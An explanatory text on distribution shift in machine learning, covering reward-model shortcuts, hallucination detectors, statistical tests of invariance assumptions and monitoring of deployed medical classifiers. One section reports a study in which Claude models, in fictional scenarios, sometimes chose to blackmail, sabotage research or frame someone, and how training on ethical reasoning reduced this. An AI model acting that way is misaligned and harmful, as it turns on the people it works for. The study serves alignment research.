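A *reward model* scores possible answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among its answers. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter pretrained model to build reward models for questions about images. They trained each reward model on one of three datasets and tested it on all three. Each dataset contained pairs of answers, with the better one labelled. Average accuracy was 91.4 per cent on the test set from the training dataset and 68.1 per cent on the other two.

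The models had learned to judge the text. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 1.2 points. In one dataset, the makers had produced the worse answers by inserting false details into good ones. This left traces in the wording that let a text-only model identify the better answer 99.5 per cent of the time.

To correct this, Li and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the full one and gave each example the weight

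text-only loss / (text-only loss + full model's loss).

If the text-only loss is 1.2 and the full model's loss is 0.4, the weight is 0.75. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.3, the weight is 0.25. Training therefore gives more weight to examples where the text is misleading or uninformative. Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4 to 90.2 per cent.

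The corrected reward model was also better at choosing the best of 64 answers. On one benchmark, the answering model scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when an ordinary reward model trained on one of the datasets chose the answers, and 44.5 when the corrected version chose them.

Unlike IRM, this method needs only one training domain, because the researchers supplied the knowledge that judging an answer about a picture should require the picture. The method would not detect a misleading feature within the image unless someone built a similar comparison model for that feature.

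### Hallucination detectors that rely on low confidence

Language models sometimes state false information as fact, which is known as *hallucination*. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the words of the answer. They assume that a model is less confident when it lacks the information to answer.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with invented profiles of 20,000 people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city, and otherwise the attribute was random. The training text contained no errors. At ρ = 0, some detectors could identify when a model made up facts about people absent from that text. At ρ = 0.9, most performed poorly, because the surname led the model to a confident guess. Detectors that use the model's internal activations also got worse.

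Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people worked less well as ρ rose. The models also recalled fewer facts about people they did know. Both problems persisted in models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The researchers then put factual questions to GPT-5 and three other models. They estimated the strength of each association from how often the names in the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the association was stronger, the models gave wrong answers with higher confidence and repeated them more consistently. The researchers could test more detectors on the two smaller models, and most of those detectors were barely better than chance for the strongest associations. The real questions may also differ in other ways, so the invented profiles give clearer evidence of cause.

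Such a detector is itself a classifier that takes confidence as input and predicts the label "true" or "invented". The relation between confidence and label changes with the strength of the shortcut, so a detector tuned on questions with weak associations is subject to posterior drift on questions with strong ones.

### Alignment training as generalisation across contexts

Developers also train language models to behave well, but the training can't cover every situation a model will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's model Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved.

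| Training data | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios (%) |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22 |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 3 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1 |

Training on similar scenarios improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice data consisted of ordinary conversations in which the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. Both the advice data and the similar scenarios with ethical reasoning reached about 1 per cent on the test, but the scenarios did so only after the researchers nearly tripled the amount of text, to about 28 times as much as the advice data. The advice data also gave a better overall result in the audits.

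The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more to this success than the difference between the advice and the test. When Kutasov and colleagues omitted the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, they made the training contexts more varied by adding descriptions of software tools that the model did not need. This made the model improve faster in the test scenarios, much as additional domains can help an image classifier.

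Pretraining can also affect how a model generalises from the same fine-tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. This is similar to the example of the cow on a beach, where the labelled pictures fit two rules and something other than the pictures must determine which one the model learns.

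### Why more data cannot guarantee stability

Pretraining does not relax the stability assumption, because a relation that held in all the pretraining data can still change in the next domain. Suppose a model classifies a website's comments as toxic or not from the comment alone, and makes no mistakes. If the website then changes its definition of toxic so that 15 per cent of comments get the opposite label, and the mix of comments stays the same, the model will misclassify 15 per cent of them, regardless of its size or how much data it was pretrained on.

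A large language model has one advantage here: it can take the new definition in its input, so the prompt serves as metadata about the domain. The assumption is now that the label is stable given both the comment and the definition. This assumption fails if the website's moderators interpret the same wording differently from the people who labelled the training data.

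## Which assumptions can be tested on the training domains?

We can use training data to test whether a relation holds in the domains already collected, but not whether it will hold in the next one. If it does not hold in the collected domains, we know before deployment that a method assuming its invariance is not justified.

Each test below starts from the hypothesis that an assumption is true. Its *false-positive rate* is how often it rejects a true assumption, and the usual target is 5 per cent. Its *power* is how often it rejects a false one. A test with low power passes almost every assumption, true or false, so a pass is informative only if the power is high.

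| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | Test on held-out data from the training domains | Common source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(X) has the same distribution | DANN, CORAL, MMD | Can a classifier tell the domains apart from Φ(X)? | The classifier is too simple |
| Φ(X) has the same distribution given Y | CDANN | Can it do so within each class? | Rare classes supply few examples |
| The labels are equally frequent | DANN, CORAL and MMD, if matching is to cost no accuracy | Compare the share of each label | The sample does not reflect the real shares |
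| Y is independent of the domain given Φ(X) | ICP | Compare residuals, or permute domain labels within strata | The model fits badly, or the domains barely overlap |
| The average of Y given Φ(X) is the same | IRM | Compare regression weights or calibration, or use the generalised covariance measure | There are too few examples |
| The risk is the same | V-REx | Compare average losses | Some domains have harder cases |

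### Equal features and equal label frequencies

To test whether Φ(X) has the same distribution in every training domain, one can freeze the trained model, train a new classifier to predict the domain from Φ(X), and check whether it is more accurate than random guessing on held-out examples. With two equally large domains and 1,000 held-out examples, random guessing is between 46.9 and 53.1 per cent accurate 95 per cent of the time. DANN's own domain classifier cannot be used for this test because the feature extractor was trained to increase that particular classifier's error.

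The accuracy also shows how much a mismatch matters. If the best possible domain classifier has accuracy a, the share of positive predictions can differ between the two domains by at most 2a − 1. An accuracy of 55 per cent therefore allows a difference of 10 points. In the example of the two hospitals, the disease affects 50 per cent of patients at one and 90 per cent at the other, a gap of 40 points, so the error rates at the two hospitals must still sum to at least 30 points.

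A simple classifier can miss a difference between domains. In the monitor example, the exposure X₁ has mean 0 in both domains but twice the variance in the second. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, gives exposure no weight because the means are equal, so it does no better than chance. The best classifier assigns patients to the second domain if their exposure is more than 3.7 units from zero, and is right 58.3 per cent of the time.

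For class-conditional matching, the same test applies to each class separately. *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data* (2024) describes a regression version for two classes. Within each class, this version predicts one feature from others and checks whether the errors look alike in all domains, and both classes must pass. If the label is numerical, one can regress the feature on the label instead. In the monitor example, the reading X₂ would pass this test and the exposure X₁ would fail it.

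Label frequencies are the easiest to compare, but a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. For example, a test with about 1,560 patients per hospital has 80 per cent power to detect a difference between 50 and 55 per cent, but under perfect matching that difference makes only 5 percentage points of combined error unavoidable.

### Residual tests

The fourth row of the table is harder to test, because the features may take different values in different domains. A residual test deals with this in three steps:

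1. Pool the domains and fit a model that predicts Y from Φ(X).
2. Subtract each prediction from the true label to get the residual.
3. Check whether the residuals have the same distribution in every domain.

ICP fits a linear model and compares the means and variances of the residuals across domains. If the true relation is nonlinear, this test can reject it even when it is the same in every domain. Suppose Y = X² in both domains, but X lies between 0 and 1 in the first and between 1 and 2 in the second. The best straight line has slope 1 in the first domain and slope 3 in the second. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) therefore fits a nonlinear model before comparing the residuals. This approach was fairly robust across the paper's simulations, but high power was difficult to achieve when the label had more than two direct causes.

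Residual tests can also miss a real change. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, give an example where Y is X₁ plus noise in both domains, and X₂ is X₁ plus a measurement error. In the first domain, X₁ has variance 1 and the measurement error has variance 4. In the second, these variances are swapped. Regressing Y on X₂ gives a slope of 0.2 in the first domain, 0.8 in the second and 0.5 in the pooled data. Yet the pooled regression's residuals have exactly the same distribution in both domains, so ICP accepts X₂ however much data is available.

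Zhang and colleagues compare the regression coefficients and the risks directly, and report that this has higher power than ICP. Their condition would still reject exposure in the monitor example, because the risk of "predict X₁" is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other.

A test's design determines which differences it can detect. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the residuals, to check whether their means are equal, and suggests kernel tests for other differences. In simulations with 100 features, *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) found that one test detected a change in the spread of the label in 69.6 per cent of runs, while three others failed to detect it at all. A test of ICP's condition should detect such a change, but a test of IRM's condition need not, because IRM allows the spread to change.

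### The generalised covariance measure

The *generalised covariance measure* (GCM) uses a second model, which predicts the domain:

1. Predict the label from Φ(X) and record the residual.
2. Predict the domain from Φ(X) and record that residual too. With two domains, it is 1 or 0 minus the predicted probability of the second domain.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each example, and average the products.
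4. Divide the average by its standard error, and reject if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the average label given the features is the same in both domains, the part of the label that the features don't explain should be unrelated to the domain, so the average product should be near zero. The second step protects against small errors in the first. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) found that a GCM test kept its false-positive rate when the model omitted a nonlinear effect, whereas a Wald test, which relies on the model being correct, rejected too often.

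The measure can miss differences between domains that cancel when averaged. In the monitor example, a patient with a given exposure and reading has a higher expected severity in the second domain than in the first if the reading exceeds the exposure, and a lower one if the reading is below the exposure. The average product for the pair X₁ and X₂ is therefore zero, even though their weights differ between domains. Multiplying each product by X₂ − X₁ before averaging would remove the cancellation.

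### Permutation within strata

A permutation test estimates from the data themselves how large a difference chance would produce:

1. Group examples with similar features into strata.
2. Measure how much the residuals differ between domains within each stratum, and combine the results into one number.
3. Shuffle the domain labels within each stratum and recalculate this number, for example 100 times.
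4. Reject if the original number is larger than at least 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

Shuffling within strata keeps the mix of features in each domain unchanged. In the earlier covariate shift example, two hospitals differ only in the share of patients over 65, and the disease affects 50 per cent of patients at the first and 74 per cent at the second. Shuffling all the patients together would make this gap look like a change in the relation between age and disease, even though the disease rate within each age group is the same at both hospitals.

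### Calibration in each domain

For a trained classifier, calibration is a simpler check. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 70 per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent are positive. If it is calibrated in every training domain, its prediction is a feature that meets IRM's condition. One can test this by grouping held-out examples by predicted probability and comparing how often the outcome is positive in each domain.

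In Colored MNIST, a model that relies on colour alone is 85 per cent confident in both training domains, but it is right 80 per cent of the time in one and 90 per cent in the other. About 200 images per domain are enough to detect this difference in accuracy with 80 per cent power.

Checking calibration can also expose rules that satisfy IRMv1 without being invariant. In Kamath and colleagues' version with 10 per cent noise, the rule learned with IRMv1 predicts 0.294 when shape is 1 and colour is −1, but the average label in that group is 0.38 in one training domain and 0.50 in the other. Comparing the average label with the prediction at each predicted value reveals these errors, which IRMv1's penalty does not detect.

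### How much data does the monitor example need?

The regression of severity on both features gives the monitor reading a weight of 0.909 in the first domain and 0.952 in the second. With n examples per domain, the squared standard error of each weight is v/n, where

v = (residual variance) / (variance of X₂ given X₁) = σ²/(σ² + 1)².

This is 10/121 ≈ 0.083 in the first domain and 20/441 ≈ 0.045 in the second. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, the usual formula gives

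n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.083 + 0.045) / (0.952 − 0.909)² ≈ 540.

With 100 examples per domain, the standard error of the difference is about 0.036. The true difference is only 1.2 standard errors, which gives the test a power of about 23 per cent, so it would pass a pair of features that includes the unstable one about three times out of four. Reporting the 95 per cent confidence interval, which would typically run from −0.03 to 0.11, would show this uncertainty better than reporting only that the pair passed.

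Testing the variance of the residuals gives a very different result. The table lists how many examples per domain each test needs for 80 per cent power.

| Features | Comparing regression weights | Comparing the variance of pooled residuals |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ (exposure) | No difference to detect | about 70 |
| X₁ and X₂ | about 540 | about 18,000 |
| X₂ (monitor reading) | about 1,000 | about 68,000 |

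A test on the whole residual distribution rejects the true cause (X₁) first, because the noise in severity changes between domains. With 100 examples per domain, a test that compares variances rejects X₁ about 93 per cent of the time. A test that compares weights rejects it only at the false-positive rate, because the weight on X₁ alone is 1 in both domains.

Comparing only the average residual between the domains would be too lenient a test. Every variable in the example has mean zero in both domains, so the average residual is zero for all three sets of features, and all three would pass. Testing IRM's condition requires comparing the domains' average labels at different values of the features, as a comparison of weights does.

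### How often do the tests raise false alarms?

These calculations assume that the analyst knows the relation is linear. When the form of the relation is unknown, even the false-positive rate is uncertain. Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that no known useful test of conditional independence keeps its false-positive rate at the intended level for every distribution, so researchers have to check the tests by simulation.

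Patel compared five designs on simulated data with ten features, five domains and samples of 2,000. Each design tested the label's true direct causes, so every rejection was a false alarm. The relationship between the label and its causes was a straight line, a curve that keeps rising, or a curve that levels off. The last column instead shows how often each design rejected a set that also contained an effect of the label.

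| Design | False positives, linear (%) | Rising curve (%) | Levelling curve (%) | Power against an added effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata based on the predicted label | 49.3 | 50.0 | 24.0 | 81 |
| GCM | 100 | 100 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Flexible model, no strata | 6.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 86 |
| Flexible model, strata based on the features | 6.7 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 28 |
| The same, with an adjustment within strata | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 16 |

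Patel preferred the fourth design, which permutes domain labels within strata. Its three false-positive rates, which range from 6.0 to 8.7 per cent, are all above the 5 per cent target, although each comes from only 150 runs. The two lower rates could easily be due to chance, but a test with a true rate of 5 per cent would reach 8.7 per cent only about one time in 25, so the highest is harder to dismiss.

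The other designs went wrong for different reasons:

- **Strata based on the predicted label** put together examples with the same prediction but quite different features. The model's errors then differed between domains even though the true relation did not.
- **The GCM** has to predict the domain from the features. The simulated shifts were so large that the features nearly determined the domain, which left few comparable examples. Weakening the regularisation of the regressions reduced the false-positive rate from 100 to 13.3 per cent. Patel still blames the lack of overlap, but the size of the drop suggests that regularisation caused much of the problem.
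- **The flexible model without strata** did well on the first two relations. On the levelling curve, the spread of the residuals depended on the features, so domains with different features had different residuals.
- **The adjustment within strata** lowered the false-positive rate slightly but also removed part of the difference that the test was looking for.

All five designs almost always detected a missing direct cause. The low power in the last column matters more for domain generalisation, because the relation between the label and a feature it causes can reverse. The preferred design passes such a feature 72 per cent of the time. Patel considers this acceptable because the search starts with small sets and stops at the true causes before it reaches larger ones. But someone who wants the most accurate set that passes will search the larger sets too.

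Errors also accumulate over many tests. In a smaller study with eight simulated models, at least 92 per cent of individual decisions agreed with the theory at each sample size. But with 500 examples, the set of true causes passed and every smaller set failed in only 38 per cent of models. With 2,000 examples, this rose to 88 per cent.

The comparison may also make the tests look better than they are, since it uses only simulated data. In attempts to build a benchmark with real data, Patel could not control the false-positive rate.

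### Alternatives to accepting or rejecting

A Bayesian analysis replaces the yes-or-no decision with a probability for each set of features. Wu and colleagues' *Bayesian Invariant Prediction* gives a set S the probability

P(S | data) ∝ P(S) × ∏ g(y | x_S) / pₑ(y | x_S),

where the product runs over all examples. Here g is one model fitted to all domains together, and pₑ is a separate model for the example's own domain. If S is invariant, one model fits as well as several, and the ratio stays near 1. Otherwise the separate models fit better and the probability of S falls.

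A posterior over feature sets keeps information that ICP discards when it takes an intersection. If two correlated features are interchangeable, ICP may report neither, while the posterior can divide its probability between the set containing one and the set containing the other. An approximate version of the method handled gene data with 6,169 features, too many to search every subset.

The posterior still depends on the assumption that some set leaves the whole distribution of the label unchanged, which the monitor example violates. With normal distributions, equal prior probabilities and 100 examples per domain, exposure alone would typically have a posterior probability a few hundred times lower than the monitor reading alone. More data would widen this gap.

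Kühne and colleagues keep the tests but reduce the effect of a single wrong decision by averaging the predictions from all sets of features that pass an invariance test and also predict well in the training domains. The method still relies on the tests, so a feature that wrongly passes them can enter several of the averaged models.

### Are the domain labels informative?

Every test in the table passes trivially if the domains are random parts of one dataset. A first check is to train a classifier to predict the domain from the input and the label together. If it does no better than chance, the domains offer no evidence about what varies.

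Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because hospitals can differ in ways unrelated to the unstable feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves, for one class of models, that no amount of data can identify the invariant features if the environmental features relate to the label in the same way in every training domain.

The domain must also be neither a cause nor an effect of the label, as Heinze-Deml and colleagues require. If a specialist hospital receives patients because their disease is severe, severity differs between hospitals even among patients with the same exposure. The test then rejects the true causes, although the disease works the same way in every hospital.

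Wrong domain labels can do more harm than too few domains. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, tested a method that recovers hidden variables from changes between domains. Using fewer domains made the results slightly worse, but incorrect labels sometimes made the method much less accurate than always guessing the average.

*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for trained models. The method replaces a feature's values with random draws from a reference domain and measures how much the model's output changes. If this change varies in size between domains, the feature is classified as spurious. The method needs at least three domains, and the domains other than the reference must not all be equally far from it. When shifts are weak, halving them reduces the signal about sixteenfold.

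The calculation does not use the labels, and for a linear model it depends only on how the feature is distributed. It is therefore closer to a test of whether the feature has the same distribution in every domain than to a test of how the label depends on it. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that it can misclassify a causal feature, such as age, when its distribution differs between hospitals.

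### A predictor that passes every test

Even unlimited data and perfect tests leave the stability assumption open. Kühne and colleagues give an example that one can picture as two sensors at each of several sites. Both readings contain the same offset δ, which differs from site to site, and the first sensor also responds to the label:

- Y = ε₀
- X₁ = δ + Y + ε₁
- X₂ = δ + ε₂

The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the offset, so the rule (X₁ − X₂)/3 has a mean squared error of 2/3 at every training site, compared with 1 for always predicting 0.

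This rule passes every test in the table. Its predictions have the same distribution at each site, both overall and for any given label, and so do the labels. The label is independent of the site given the prediction, and the rule's risk is the same at every site.

If the first sensor breaks at a new site and returns only noise with mean 0 and variance 1, while the second still contains the offset δ, the rule's mean squared error becomes 1 + (2 + δ²)/9. With an offset of 3, this is about 2.2, more than twice the error from ignoring both sensors. Tests on the training sites would have revealed this weakness only if the first sensor had already failed at one of them.

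## How can one check the assumptions for a particular deployment?

Data from the new site would have exposed the broken sensor. The two sensors have the same average reading at every training site, but their averages differ by the offset at the new site. About fifty labelled examples would very probably have shown that the rule's error had more than tripled. The checks one can run depend on how much data is available from the target site.

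### With no data from the target

The first step is to list the expected differences between the training domains and the target, and to note which part of the data each one changes.

| Expected difference | What changes | Methods at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | How common each input is | DANN, CORAL, MMD |
| A more common disease | How common each label is | DANN, CORAL, MMD, IRM |
| A new scanner | How a given condition looks in the image | CDANN, and any model that relies on the old appearance |
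| Use of the model before treatment instead of after | The link between signs of treatment and the label | ERM |
| A new definition of the disease | The label for a given input | Every method that predicts from the input alone |

The second step is to hold out some of the training domains and test on them, as in leave-one-domain-out validation. If one expects a particular change, the most relevant results come from holding out the domains that differ from the rest in the most similar way. For example, if the model will be used at a hospital with a new type of scanner, one would hold out every training hospital with an unusual scanner. If it will be used next year, one would hold out the latest year of data.

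Accuracy on a single held-out domain can be a misleading guide to accuracy on other unseen domains. Galstyan and colleagues found essentially no correlation across models between accuracy on two unseen hospitals in Camelyon17. On their version of Colored MNIST, the correlation between accuracy on two unseen domains ranged from 0.31 for DANN to 0.98 for the method that penalises dependence between features and domain. Looking at the result for each held-out domain is therefore better than looking only at the average.

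### Where does the error on an unseen domain come from?

When a model fails on an omitted domain, Galstyan and colleagues' decomposition helps to locate the fault. It keeps the representation fixed, refits only the last layer, and compares four errors:

- **A** is the trained model's error on the training domains.
- **B** is the error on the omitted domain after refitting the last layer on that domain alone.
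- **C** is the error on the omitted domain after refitting one last layer on all the domains together.
- **D** is the original model's error on the omitted domain.

The error D is the sum of four parts: A + (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C). Each refit should use one portion of the data, and each error should be computed on another, so that overfitting does not distort the comparison. The table shows this decomposition for the pooled rule in the monitor example, with the reversed monitor as the omitted domain and squared error as the loss. The remedies follow from the definitions.

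| Part | Monitor example | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training underfitting (A) | 0.94 | Weaken the penalty or train longer |
| Test inseparability (B − A) | −0.03 | Better features, from pretraining or more varied data |
| Training-test misalignment (C − B) | 17.1 | Alignment within classes, domain information, or a separate last layer for the target |
| Classifier non-invariance (D − C) | 55.6 | Keep the features and change how the last layer is trained |

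Refitting on the reversed domain alone gives an error of 0.91, so the features contain enough information to predict well there. Classifier non-invariance is the largest part, but a better common last layer would not make the predictions accurate, because even the best one has an error of 18.0, barely below the 20 from always predicting 0. One should therefore check C itself as well as the differences. Accurate predictions here would require information about the domain or labels from it.

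In Camelyon17, inseparability made up the largest part of the error for the models that did well, which is why fixed pretrained features helped so much. With those features, Galstyan and colleagues estimated C at 6.2 per cent on the test hospital. ERM's error was 7.7 per cent, or 7.0 per cent without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and IRM's was 8.1 per cent, so a better last layer could have reduced the error only slightly.

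The decomposition assumes equal label frequencies. If the omitted domain has more cases from an easy class, its error can stay low even though the model recognises each class less well. Refitting can also miss the best solution. On the validation hospital, the estimate of C was 12.3 per cent, but one ERM model had an error of 9.7 per cent.

### With unlabelled data from the target

Unlabelled inputs allow three checks. One of them tests for *input shift* with a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from target inputs, as in the tests on the training domains.

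The same classifier can find regions that the training data do not cover. If the training and target samples are the same size, a probability of 95 per cent for "target" means that such inputs are 19 times as common in the target data as in the training data. If a fifth of the new patients are in such regions, the training data provide little information about those patients. The classifier should use the model's features or medically meaningful variables, because a harmless mark in the corner of an image can identify a hospital perfectly.

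The third check is for label shift. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of ill patients and 5 per cent of healthy ones. If it flags 20 per cent of patients at a new hospital, and only the label frequencies have changed, the share p who are ill satisfies

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.20,

so p is 20 per cent. But suppose the true share is 10 per cent and a new scanner has raised the false-positive rate to 15 per cent. The model then flags 21.5 per cent of patients, and the same calculation gives 22 per cent. Adjusting the predictions to this figure would make them worse.

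Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to separate these causes:

1. Compare the model's outputs, and features from a separate network trained without labels, between reference images and new ones.
2. If either differs, estimate the new label frequencies and resample the reference images to match.
3. If the features no longer differ, conclude that only the label frequencies changed.
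4. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. If resampling removed a difference in the outputs, conclude that the label frequencies changed as well.

They tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, resampled to create known shifts. With 1,000 test images, the method correctly identified 95 per cent of changes in label frequency and 85 per cent of mixed shifts. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, it identified 89 per cent of changes in scanner or source. Both kinds of comparison were necessary, because in chest X-rays comparing the outputs alone detected fewer than 5 per cent of changes in the proportion of women.

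The method cannot report posterior drift. If a hospital changes only its definition of pneumonia, the images and the model's outputs stay the same, so the method reports no shift. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes types of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit. A *prediction set* lists several labels when a single label would be too uncertain, and the paper requires it to include the true label for, say, 90 per cent of the cases in each class. Two targets can have identical inputs even though a disease affects an additional group of patients in one of them. Without labels, a method must produce the same sets in both, so it either misses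 too many cases in one target or lists the disease unnecessarily in the other. More unlabelled data cannot solve this problem without a further assumption, such as pure label shift.

### Can one predict accuracy without labels?

Several algorithms are designed to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. A simple one, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), uses the model's confidence. If a model is right on 85 per cent of its validation data, ATC finds the confidence level that 85 per cent of those examples exceed. If only 70 per cent of the target examples exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 70 per cent. This assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way in the source and target domains.

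*ODP-Bench* tested ten such algorithms on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. It measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance, and counted an algorithm as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Target data | ATC | Average of ten algorithms | Effective algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificially corrupted photographs) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 9 |
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.55 | 5 |
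| Amazon reviews | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 2 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, worst group) | 0.05 | −0.25 | 1 |

At least half the algorithms were effective on only 6 of the 25 datasets without artificial corruption. The four corrupted datasets were not all easy either, since only two algorithms were effective on one of them. Even an algorithm with a high rank correlation, which can rank models, may not predict how accurate a hospital's chosen model will be.

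A stronger assumption can make the problem solvable. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) estimates performance under *sparse joint shift*, where only a few features change together with the label. But again, one cannot tell from the unlabelled data whether this assumption holds at a new site.

### With a few labels from the target

Labels for a random sample of target cases give a direct estimate of accuracy. With n labels and accuracy p, the 95 per cent interval extends about

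1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

either side of the estimate. At 80 per cent accuracy, 100 labels give about ±8 percentage points, and ±2 points takes about 1,500 labels. A hundred labels can therefore reveal a collapse but not a small decline.

Prediction-powered inference can narrow the interval by averaging model-based predictions over many unlabelled cases and using the labelled ones to correct the average. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) warns that the estimate needs adjusting if the labelled and unlabelled cases have different inputs, as they would if doctors sent only difficult images for a second reading.

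When a class is rare, a random sample must be larger to include enough labelled cases of it. For two classes, 90 per cent coverage in each and 95 per cent confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 42 labelled cases of a class before it can do better than always including that class. If 1 per cent of patients have the disease, a random sample would need about 4,200 patients to include 42 with it. Selecting known cases from medical records requires fewer patients, but those cases must be typical of the ones the model will be used on.

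With labels, one can also detect posterior drift by repeating the calibration check on the target. If 100 labels are split into four equal groups, the confidence interval around a rate of 70 per cent in a group is ±18 points, so the check detects only large changes.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide a rise in error according to its cause. They train a classifier to separate training from target inputs, and use its probabilities to weight both samples towards the inputs they share. Suppose a model is wrong for 10 per cent of younger and 30 per cent of older patients in training, where half are older. At the target, nine tenths are older, and the error among them has risen to 40 per cent. The overall error rises from 20 to 37 per cent, in three steps:

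| Step | Error after the step (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Move from the training inputs to the shared inputs | 25.9 | 5.9 |
| Replace the training labels with the target labels | 33.8 | 7.9 |
| Move from the shared inputs to the target inputs | 37.0 | 3.2 |

Only the middle step measures posterior drift. Cai and colleagues link each step to a remedy and tried them on census data, where a model predicts whether a person has a job:

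- **Frequent but difficult inputs:** reweight the training data. When young people were overrepresented in training, this raised accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 per cent.
- **A changed relation between inputs and label:** add a missing input or collect target labels. A model trained in West Virginia was right for 61 per cent of people in Maryland. Adding education to the inputs raised this to 70 per cent.
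- **Inputs that are rare or absent in training:** collect data on them. When the training data contained nobody over 25, adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent.

They also applied the method to features that DANN learned from satellite images. Compared with ERM, DANN lost less accuracy from shifts in the distribution of the features but more from changes in the relation between features and label, so it did no better overall.

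An average can still hide a group for which the model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore tests for such groups separately for each kind of shift. An expert first chooses the minimum group size and the minimum decline in performance that matter.

Reweighting seldom explains every difference between sites. In *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) cite several multi-site studies in which substantial variation, often with no consistent direction, remained after adjustment for the recorded inputs. If the remaining variation looks random, they recommend pooling data instead of reweighting each example more aggressively.

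### What should monitoring measure after release?

A model that passes these checks can fail later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring after release. The paper recommends separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a margin set in advance.

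A shift can be detectable without being harmful, as an experiment on chest X-rays shows. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their contrast. A monitor on the features of two public classifiers raised an alarm in 97 per cent of cases, and a monitor on their outputs did so in 52 per cent. They then changed the features only in directions that do not affect the last layer's output, so the predictions stayed the same. The feature monitor raised an alarm every time and the output monitor never did. Neither feature-based measure predicted the main measure of harm better than a simple average from the training conditions. Both classifiers did poorly on these X-rays even before the changes, so the effects may differ in size for a good model.

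Output monitors miss some changes too, such as a new disease definition, which leaves the outputs unchanged. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* adds a measure of agreement between human readers and AI at two NHS Trusts in England. At one site, agreement rose over time. This could mean that the AI is doing well or that readers have started to defer to it, so agreement can't replace labels from people who have not seen the AI's answer.

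Those labels can come from a modest routine of labelling thirty random cases a week. This adds up to about 1,560 a year, enough to estimate accuracy with an interval of ±2 points. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 140 labels, or five weeks. The alarm threshold must allow for repeated testing, because 52 weekly tests at the 5 per cent level would produce two or three false alarms a year.

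### A chest X-ray classifier moves to a new hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) provides data for a full example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested them on X-rays from Indiana University's network.

A list of known differences already identifies the main risks:

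- **Label frequencies:** 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images had the label "pneumonia", against 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.
- **Labelling rule:** at Mount Sinai, a report that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility counted as positive. The other two sources were stricter, so the same image could receive different labels.
- **Patients:** most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.
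- **Marks in the image:** a network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of images from the two training sources, partly from metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

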